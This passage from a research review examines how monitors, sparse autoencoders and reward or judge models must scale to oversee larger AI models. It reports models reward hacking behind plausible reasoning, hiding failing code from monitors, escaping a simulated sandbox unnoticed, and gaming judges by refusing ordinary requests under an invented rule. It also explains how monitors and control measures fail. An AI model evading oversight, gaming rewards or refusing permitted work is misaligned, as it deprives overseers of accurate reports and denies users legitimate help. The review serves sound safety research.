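A larger dictionary could be a poor remedy in some cases. Some concepts vary continuously, although most work on dictionaries assumes that a concept is either present or absent, so that one latent is enough for it. Days of the week, for example, might lie around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. A dictionary can describe the circle with a few latents, or it can assign a separate latent to each short stretch of it and reduce the error slightly more.

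*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, by Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath, works out what happens if training favours these small gains. ("Feature manifold" is the mathematical term for a concept that occupies a curve or surface.) Suppose that the i-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to i⁻⁽¹⁺ᵅ⁾, and that giving a concept m latents reduces its error in proportion to m⁻ᵝ. Training then divides the latents among concepts to make the total error as small as possible:

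- If β is larger than α, common concepts are soon described well enough, and the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of latents.
- If β is smaller than α, common concepts keep absorbing latents. The number of concepts found grows only as the number of latents to the power (1 + β) ÷ (1 + α).

In one simulation, only the most common concept was curved, and every other concept needed a single latent. With β far below α, a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million concepts. This differs from dead latents because every latent is in use and the reconstruction error keeps falling, but most of the latents don't represent anything a safety team would want to know about.

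In this regime, the error falls as the number of latents raised to the power −β. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for some artificial shapes (hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions). At that rate, halving the error would take about a million times as many latents. Adding latents would always reduce the error further, but no company could afford enough of them to reduce it much.

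They don't know whether real dictionaries are in this position, and their own experiments give good reason to doubt it. Every point on the hollow spheres was the same distance from the centre, whereas a concept in real activations can vary in strength. When they added that variation, the dictionaries stopped dividing up the shape after about two latents per dimension, leaving the remaining latents free for other concepts.

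If thousands of latents covered one curve, many of them would point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope's dictionaries and found few. They found more in an image-recognition model, but some of those could be duplicates.

None of this was measured on target models of different sizes. Even if curved concepts absorb latents, they would explain a failure on larger models only if those models contained more curved concepts or represented them in more detail.

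### Dictionaries with random parts

The tests may also be unable to detect whether extra budget helped. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary dictionaries with three kinds that had little opportunity to learn: ones with decoder directions fixed at random values, ones with fixed encoder weights, and ones whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starts. For the last kind, they calculated that the chance of any latent lining up with an arbitrary feature of the model was below 10⁻³¹⁵.

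The dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had about 74,000 latents. The closest random version came remarkably near the fully trained one:

| Test | Fully trained | Closest random version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

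Across repeated runs, full training still had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons of explained variation, 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for changing facts, but the differences were small. If learning the directions properly adds only 3 points to the accuracy of explanations, doubling the training budget may add too little to notice. Researchers could then conclude that the tool has reached its limit when the test is just too insensitive to detect the improvement.

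A larger dictionary could also score higher on tests of concept detection without having learned anything more about the model. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and gave the dictionaries exactly 3,200 latents. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, while a design like OpenAI's recovered 43%. In an easier version where every feature was equally common, the OpenAI-like design recovered 99.9% of the features and another design recovered 3 of the 3,200. Every dictionary had the right number of latents, so the differences came from the method. On real activations, however, the OpenAI-like design had no comparable advantage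 over random versions.

Insufficient training may still be part of the explanation. Korznikov and colleagues trained all their dictionaries for real models on 500 million tokens, so they couldn't see whether more training would widen the gap to the random versions. After 5% of training, one dictionary explained 80% of the variation, compared with 86% at the end, yet most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that a dictionary learns to rebuild activations long before its individual latents settle. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

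### An experiment that separates budget from floor

Researchers need to vary a tool's budget at every target size to tell whether it fails on larger models because its budget is too small or because the lowest error it can reach rises with model size. Wu and Wei did this for probes by varying the number of labels for every target. For dictionaries, Koriagin and colleagues varied dictionary size, training length and data together, but on only one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

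The Qwen3 comparison would be natural to extend. The table lists the number of latents for three ways of choosing dictionary size, all starting from 32,000 for the smallest model.

| Target | Fixed size | Constant overhead | In proportion to parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32,000 | 57,000 | 75,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32,000 | 90,000 | 151,000 |

Koriagin and colleagues tested the fixed sizes. If the error stayed level in the constant-overhead column, dictionaries could keep up with their targets using a constant share of running compute. If it stayed level only in the last column, a would be 1 and the overhead would rise. If it rose even in the last column, the researchers would have to try larger dictionaries before concluding that the floor was rising. In every column, training data should grow with the number of latents, and the share of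 dead latents should stay low because dead latents add no usable capacity.

Researchers would next check for saturation by increasing the budget for each target until the error levelled off. They would fit a separate curve, with its own floor, to each target's results and test it by predicting the error at a larger budget left out of the fit. If the floor is the same for every target, some value of a will put all the results on one curve when they plot the error against T ÷ Nᵃ. No value of a will do this if the larger targets level off at higher errors.

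Doubling the budget once isn't a sufficient check. When β is 0.05, doubling the latents reduces the error by only 3.4%, which random variation between training runs could hide. A tenfold increase reduces it by 11%, so testing a wide range of budgets is more informative than testing many closely spaced ones.

The tool may also stop improving because it uses its budget badly. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found this with AI agents that search the web. Under a standard method, allowing more searches eventually stopped helping because the agents didn't use the extra ones. Agents that were made aware of their remaining budget continued to improve. A monitor that investigates suspicious behaviour could have the same problem.

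How the tool divides its work also matters. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) includes a control for this, which compares two arms with the same total budget. In one arm, a language model judges a whole set of decisions in a single call. In the other, several calls each judge some of the decisions. Compute per decision is equal, so a difference in accuracy must come from how many decisions the model handles at once. Without such a control, a monitor might seem too weak for a larger target when the actual problem was that it had too much to read in one call.

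When one tool explains latents and another scores the explanations, either tool could cause a failure. *DECODE* (2026) generates three explanations for each latent and scores each explanation in three ways. If all nine scores are low, the latent itself is a likely cause. If one explanation scores much higher than the others, the explainer probably needed more attempts.

The tests should include a dictionary with random parts at every size, so that researchers can subtract what a larger dictionary gains by chance. They should also measure more than reconstruction, because a budget large enough to reconstruct activations may be far too small to find the same latents in a second training run.

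Training four dictionary sizes for three training lengths, with three repeats, on each of the three Qwen3 models would take 108 runs. That is a reasonable amount of work, given that Koriagin and colleagues' main experiment took 96 runs on a single model, although the largest dictionaries would need more compute per run.

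## Language-model monitors and the gap in capability

A monitor reads a target model's text, whereas probes and dictionaries work on its activations. The monitor has to understand the text well enough to recognise that something is wrong. Larger monitors generally catch more, but stronger targets are often harder to catch. The newest models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and a larger monitor can't recover evidence that isn't in the text.

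### What monitors read and how developers can improve them

Monitors differ in how much of the target's work they read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that language models commonly review an agent's actions (the commands it runs and the tools it uses), its written reasoning or both.

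Developers can use more compute on a monitor in three ways. They can choose a larger model, which raises the compute for every token it processes. They can have it reason for longer about each case. They can also train it on more examples, which raises the compute needed to build it but not to run it.

The overhead of longer reasoning depends on how much the monitor reads. The 8-billion-parameter monitor in the earlier example had an overhead of 8% on the invented 100-billion-parameter target. Writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning about a 10,000-token record raises that to only 8.8%, but writing 2,000 tokens about a 500-token chat raises it to 40%.

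In early results, Apollo Research got clear improvements from using more compute per case on ensembles, in which several monitors judge the same record and the system combines their verdicts. More elaborate methods, such as monitors that investigate with software tools or debate each other, didn't beat simple ensembles. An ensemble of five equal monitors takes about five times as much compute as one.

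### Three monitor sizes and stronger targets

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger monitors are better at catching reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They trained models on maths problems with one of two flaws added deliberately. In one version, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In the other, the program that marked the answers accepted any negative number.

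The models learned to exploit both flaws while writing reasoning that looked like an honest attempt. With the second flaw, for example, a model could work through a problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of its answer. To identify cheating, Wang and colleagues either swapped the disguised answer for a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed, or regraded the solution with a program that had no flaw, so their labels didn't depend on anyone interpreting the reasoning.

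They then gave the solutions to Qwen2.5 monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters and asked whether each solution was genuine. They repeated this for eight targets, four for each flaw. Larger monitors did better in every case, but the 72-billion-parameter monitor was only slightly better than the 14-billion one, despite using about five times as much compute per token. Stronger targets were also harder to catch, because they wrote more convincing reasoning.

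In the earlier formula, b = r/s, r is the added difficulty of larger targets and s is the gain from extra compute. Here r appears to be positive, unlike for Wu and Wei's probes, and s appears to be small above 14 billion parameters. So b could be well above 1, and monitors would then have to grow faster than the models they inspect.

There are good reasons to doubt that estimate. Wang and colleagues gave their monitors instructions but no training for the task. The largest monitor was also much larger than the targets, so lower capability probably doesn't explain why it missed the cheating. It may have had too little evidence, in which case a larger compute budget would not have prevented the failures.

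### Training data can partly replace size

Apollo fine-tunes monitors by having a leading model write its reasoning about labelled records. A smaller model learns to imitate that reasoning and is then refined with reinforcement learning. Researchers have tried a similar method on nine open-weight models, ranging from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to the much larger Kimi-K2.6. These monitors were given an agent's actions but not its reasoning.

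The researchers trained a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. In every family, the larger model did better on tests unlike its training data. They also varied the number of training records from 204 to 8,688. More records generally helped, but most of the improvement came at the low end of that range. Smaller models gained more from the added records than larger models in the same family, so more training data can partly make up for using a smaller monitor.

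After training, a 27-billion-parameter monitor did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small commercial models that were only prompted. The strongest commercial models still did better, but they cost more to run.

As in the earlier fine-tuning example, training takes very little compute. If each of the 8,688 records had 20,000 tokens, training a 27-billion-parameter monitor on them for one pass would take about three millionths of the compute used to train the hypothetical target model. Generating the example judgements would take additional compute.

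These experiments provide evidence about s, but because none of them varied the size of the target, they can't show how much larger a monitor needs to be when the target grows.

### Overseeing a more capable model

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varies the capability of both models. The researchers had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop a target that has instructions to defeat it. From the win rates of all the pairings, they gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as a target. Elo ratings come from chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time:

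overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((target's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model played as well as possible. Models playing a simple counting game followed this pattern.

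The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the target's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | How ratings change as models become more capable | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Overseers improve, targets stay level | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
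| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Both improve, targets faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | Overseers improve, targets stay roughly level | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half of the debates, so even 51.7% is poor. These percentages are calculated from the fitted lines, assuming that developers use the best number of intermediate overseers.

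The slopes of those lines can be turned into a rough scaling exponent. Suppose that multiplying a model's compute by ten always adds the same number of points to its general rating. To keep the same chance of winning, the overseer's game rating has to rise as much as the target's, which gives:

b = target's slope ÷ overseer's slope

By this estimate, the exponent b is close to 0 for Debate and Wargames, between 0 and 1 for Mafia, and above 1 for Backdoor Code. But a low exponent doesn't guarantee good oversight. In Wargames, more capable targets hardly did better, but the overseer was still likely to lose, so it would need to be more capable even if the target never improved.

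The high exponent for Backdoor Code is also misleading. To win, the target had to write a program that passed its ordinary tests, gave a wrong answer on a chosen input and didn't make the overseer suspicious. More capable targets won more often because they were better at writing flaws that worked. Working flaws written by more capable targets were no more likely to fool the overseer, so r may have been close to zero for detection alone.

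This result differs from Wang and colleagues', perhaps because the monitors had to judge different things. A flaw in a program is present in the code regardless of the model's explanation. In the maths problems, the monitor had to judge whether the written reasoning had actually produced the answer, and better writing made that harder.

The games are simple compared with real oversight. Engels and colleagues point out that the flaws hidden in the games were often obvious to people, and that playing the role of an AI that tries to escape is very different from escaping. Chatbot Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of capability.

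### Closing the gap in steps

Developers could try to bridge a large gap with a series of overseers. A trusted model would oversee a slightly more capable one, which would then be trusted to oversee the next. Each step would be easier than crossing the whole gap at once, but every step would have to succeed. Two independent steps that each had an 80% chance of success would both succeed only 64% of the time.

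Engels and colleagues worked out when the extra steps are worthwhile. Suppose that overseers and targets improve at the same rate and that the game strongly favours the overseer. The total chance of failure over n steps is then roughly proportional to:

n × 10^(gap ÷ (400 × n))

For a gap of 400 points, this gives 10 with one step, 6.3 with two and 6.5 with three. Two steps therefore reduce the chance of failure by about 37% compared with one, and a third raises it slightly. If the game favours the target when both models are equally capable, a single step appears to be best.

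These steps don't let a small monitor watch a much larger model directly. With two steps across a 400-point gap, the final overseer is only 200 points below the target. The developer still needs a capable monitor, and can use the earlier step to make that monitor trustworthy.

### Monitors as capable as their targets

Some companies avoid much of the gap by using their best models as monitors. In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that uses its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review its own coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system examines the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session, then sends suspicious cases to people. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call monitors the main oversight of AI companies' internal agents and observe that companies often build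 these monitors from their own internal models.

A monitor that is always the same size as its target has b = 1 and, if it reads every token once, an overhead of about 100%. That is five times OpenAI's estimate of its own monitoring overhead, so the company presumably doesn't check everything with a model as large as the target. A monitor that waits until a session ends avoids rereading earlier text, but it can't stop a harmful action in progress.

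OpenAI extended its monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that monitors now check all of the model's work with tools, including work for customers, for signs of misalignment, at a "significant compute cost". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that inside the company, the system can alert staff, who can stop the work.

### Reasoning that the target doesn't write down

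Even a monitor as capable as its target needs evidence in the target's output to catch cheating. Wang and colleagues showed this by varying how much work it took to exploit a hint. When the hint stated the answer, such as 12, the model could copy it without comment, and the 72-billion-parameter monitor often missed the cheating. The same monitor could catch the cheating when the hint was a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3, because the model tended to write out the steps.

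In 2025, leading models still wrote out most of the reasoning they needed for hard problems. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade whether a person could follow the reasoning of five models and whether that reasoning contained every step needed to reach the answer. All five models scored above 95% on both measures. The researchers chose difficult problems and looked only at correct answers, because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything may write reasoning that has little to do with how it found the answer.

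Newer models can solve much harder problems without written steps. AISI tested how hard a maths problem could be before models needed them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the length of tasks that Astra completes half of the time at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but describes its methods as rough.

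As this limit rises, a model can plan more kinds of misbehaviour without any sign in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that the decline appeared "across most output token lengths", so shorter answers can't be the whole explanation.

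OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. That is encouraging, but a model that reveals less could also receive fewer flags because monitors miss more. Most of OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to, so it doesn't show how often Astra would evade monitoring in ordinary use.

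Actions can provide evidence when reasoning doesn't, but simple harmful actions can go unnoticed. In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, or restricted environment, while a monitor looked only at their actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the figure excludes the many cases in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

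AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor and colleagues report that some are weakening faster than they expected. These findings don't give a scaling exponent, because the models differ in training as well as size. But they suggest that the error floor for monitors may be rising, at least for tasks that models can do without written reasoning.

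### Testing the target instead of enlarging the monitor

Wang and colleagues developed a method, TRACE, that detects some of the cheating their monitors missed. It cuts off the target's reasoning at several points and makes the target answer immediately. A model that is solving the problem usually needs most of its reasoning to get the answer right, whereas one that copied the answer can often give it almost at once, however long and careful its full reasoning looks.

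In one comparison on maths problems, TRACE had an almost perfect F1 score, which combines the share of cheating caught with the share of flags that are correct. A 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off at about 0.7 out of 1. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1.

TRACE doesn't need a larger monitor for a larger target, but it runs the target itself, so b is still 1 if the number and length of the extra answers stay the same. Suppose a target writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and the developer cuts the reasoning off at ten points and asks for five 20-token answers at each point. The target then writes another 1,000 tokens, an overhead of about 100% even if the software reuses its stored calculations. Developers could reduce the overhead by testing only a sample of the target's work.

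The method also needs a way to score each early answer, which is easier to do during training than in ordinary use. It works poorly when the target can honestly answer without reasoning, and Astra's results suggest that targets will be able to do so on more and more tasks.

### Training the target to be easier to monitor

Developers can also change the target so that its reasoning contains more evidence. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its written reasoning makes its output easier to predict. For each prompt, the model produces several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, across all the reasoning for that prompt:

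reward = [log P(output given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output given each piece of reasoning))] ÷ output length

For example, with four pieces of reasoning, an output might have a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the others, for an average of 0.275. The difference between the natural logarithms of 0.8 and 0.275 is about 1.07, so the model gets a positive reward. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the difference is zero, because the reasoning doesn't help predict which output will follow.

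Anwar and colleagues focus the training on the least informative reasoning. They also limit how much the model can change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning, which makes it less likely to develop a private code. The method doesn't use feedback from a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor checks for.

They first tested it on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, after training the model to write shorter reasoning. On difficult science questions, this training had reduced the model's monitorability from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the savings in tokens. On competition maths problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The model's size did not change, so its monitorability depended on training as well as size.

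In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this in its reasoning. A monitor caught 1.4% of these programs. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4%, while the false alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model just for writing more reasoning raised the share caught to only 3.9%. Without the limit on changes to the output, the monitor caught 54.5%, but the false alarm rate rose to 20.1%.

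Changing the target could therefore let the same monitor catch far more without making the monitor larger. But it still missed nearly two-thirds of the failing programs, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning.

The method also shifts some of the compute from the monitor to the target. For example, if shortening reduces a model's reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 500, and the new training keeps 80% of that reduction, the model writes 600 tokens. This is 20% more than the shortened version, and the monitor has more to read. If larger targets need the same proportion of extra tokens, the extra compute grows in proportion to the target's compute, even when the monitor stays small.

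## Reward models and red-team models: how strong they must be

A reward model's scores change the target, whereas probes and monitors mostly judge text the target would have produced anyway. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including any that score well by mistake. Larger reward models can withstand more training before the target exploits them, but the evidence conflicts on whether larger targets need larger reward models. A red-team model has to cause a failure, while a monitor only has to recognise one. Red-team models seem to need to be roughly as capable as the target, and a weak or short attack can make an unsafe model look safe.

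### Why rare mistakes matter in training

A flaw in a reward model affects training only if the target produces an output that triggers it and the reward model scores that output highly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined 174,760 answers that a target wrote before training, and only 19 used any of 14 known kinds of trick. Accepting all 19 would lower a reward model's accuracy on that sample by about 0.01 percentage points, too little to detect with an ordinary accuracy test.

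Training can make such answers common. GRPO, a widely used training method, has the target write several answers to each problem. It weights each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each of the four gets a weight of 1. If only one earns a reward of 1, its weight is about 2.6, and on a hard problem that answer may well be the trick.

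### The true scorer and the proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a developer can optimize a target model against an imperfect reward model. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

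They then optimised a target with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n, the target writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the target's parameters to raise the proxy's score. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept climbing, a pattern called over-optimisation.

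One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher and the true scorer rated much lower. (Single questions are noisy, and the true score recovered when the proxy had 30,000 answers to choose from. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.)

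Gao and colleagues measured how far the target had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same answers. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the true score:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The starting score is 0. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's mistakes outweigh them. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with data for up to 60,000.

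Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α ÷ 2β for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold that far, all of the gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the safe distance differs between the two methods.

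### What moves the turning point

β fell by roughly the same amount each time the proxy's size doubled. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so β alone determined the turning point. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4. Lowering β to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 and makes it about 32% higher. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more training before the true score starts to fall.

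More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the true score, but training on four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They treat the target's possible answers as random draws from a bell curve of quality, and the comparisons as partial information about which draws are best. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the greatest possible gain is approximately:

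gain = σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

Here σ is the spread in answer quality and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds ln(pM), further optimisation can't help, because the data contain no more information about which answers are better. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit on K from 6.4 to 12.6. So 500 times as much data allows about twice the KL divergence and a gain about 40% larger.

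Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a true scorer of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best true score grew roughly as the square root of ln M for every proxy size, even when a third of the labels had random errors, though for the smallest proxy the data couldn't distinguish this from growth proportional to ln M. The researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so they haven't tested the law on a target whose parameters change during training.

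Both results suggest that a reward model's budget depends on how hard the developer optimises, even if the target stays the same size. Doubling the KL divergence with the same method would require squaring the number of comparisons, which soon becomes impossible.

Collecting new comparisons during training may be a better use of the budget. Usually, the developer periodically labels the target's latest answers and retrains the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k such rounds adds β × d × ln k to the final true score and multiplies the value of d at the turning point by k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and it must fail for very large k.

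Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Some methods train the target directly on human comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), summarising this literature, notes that a target with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion under these methods. This is encouraging, but the target in effect acts as its own reward model, so the larger target also had a larger reward model.

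### Reward models that reason before scoring

Many newer reward models are language models, often called judges, that give their verdicts in words. They can use more compute per judgement by reasoning first or by voting over several attempts. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) tested a judge with 1, 8 and 32 votes on standard collections of answers. But a fixed collection doesn't contain the answers that a target would learn to write to get high scores from the judge.

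In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) trained judges of several sizes to imitate OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which served as the true scorer. To test these judges in actual training, they then trained targets with 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges.

| Judge | Agreement with true scorer | True score during training |
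|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| The same, with marking guides from the true scorer | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8 billion, taught to reason by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion, first taught to copy the true scorer's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, first taught to copy the true scorer's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

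The agreement column, where 100 is perfect, doesn't predict how training turns out. The third and fourth judges agree with the true scorer almost equally often, but training against them led to very different results. Among judges that didn't reason, larger ones delayed the decline and gave a higher peak, but none prevented the decline.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one target, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to fool the true scorer as well as the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. It refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule that banned them, and added a note praising its own refusal. Attempts to warn gpt-oss-120b about this pattern failed. The model also fooled GPT-4.1, which scored it above Gemini 2.5 on a public test of creative writing. So a target can find weaknesses in judges far more capable than itself, and a rising true score is good evidence that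 a small judge can replace a much larger one only if the true scorer is itself hard to fool.

The reasoning also takes a lot of compute. The 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the true scorer rose from 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning to 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. If the judge is the same size as the target and the answers are 500 tokens long, reading the answers adds 25% to the training compute, as in the earlier example. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning raises this to 35%, and writing 982 raises it to 74%. In practice, Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to run the judge and another 32 to train the target.

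Judges that compare answers in pairs need even more compute, because eight answers to one prompt make 28 pairs. Training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found the opposite ranking, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters trained for creative writing. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that answered immediately trained the better target model. One reasoning judge trained worse target models as its accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3%.

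The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Raychev and colleagues taught their judges to reason only by reinforcement learning, and judges trained that way also failed in Meta's study. Reasoning may help mainly when a stronger model is available for the judge to learn it from. Both studies also use a language model as the true scorer. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare 80 pairs of outputs, it preferred the immediate-answer judge's target in only 42.

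Size was more dependable. Among judges that answered immediately, each doubling in size added about 136 Elo points to the target's rating, enough to beat the earlier version about 69% of the time. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the target:

| Target | Judge | Target's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 4 billion | 1467 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1630 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1645 |

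The last two rows used about the same training compute. The target needs about 10 FLOPs per parameter for each token of an answer, which is the usual 8 for writing and training plus 2 for a frozen copy used as a reference. The judge needs about 4 per parameter because it reads every pair of answers in both orders. Both combinations come to about 96 billion FLOPs per token. But the 4-billion-parameter target takes half as much compute to run after training, so the developer would do better to put the extra training compute into the judge. This evidence is limited, because each rating comes from a single training run and highly rated writing wasn't always good. In a run where the target and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the best-rated outputs began with the same line.

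### Do larger targets need larger reward models?

Gao and colleagues found little sign that larger targets are harder for a reward model to judge. When they optimised targets with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and true scores was also nearly equal. In the earlier error formula, that would make r, the added difficulty of larger targets, close to zero. But two sizes can't establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

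The creative-writing experiments are less reassuring. When a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before answering, the two smallest targets were still improving near the end of training, at around step 460. The 4-billion-parameter target peaked at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter target at about step 130. This pattern is consistent with larger targets finding a judge's weaknesses sooner. But when the judge answered immediately, larger targets did better.

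Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap between judge and target. Targets with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters solved school maths problems, and judges of various sizes decided whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. Training made the solutions more convincing without detectably improving the targets' best answers. In one accepted solution, every step was correct until the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

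Within each family of models, larger judges were fooled less. After 100 to 150 steps of training, a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted 99% of the smaller target's wrong answers, compared with 86% for a 3-billion-parameter judge and 47% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Size mattered less across families. Training got 37% to 85% of initially rejected wrong answers past judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, depending on the judge.

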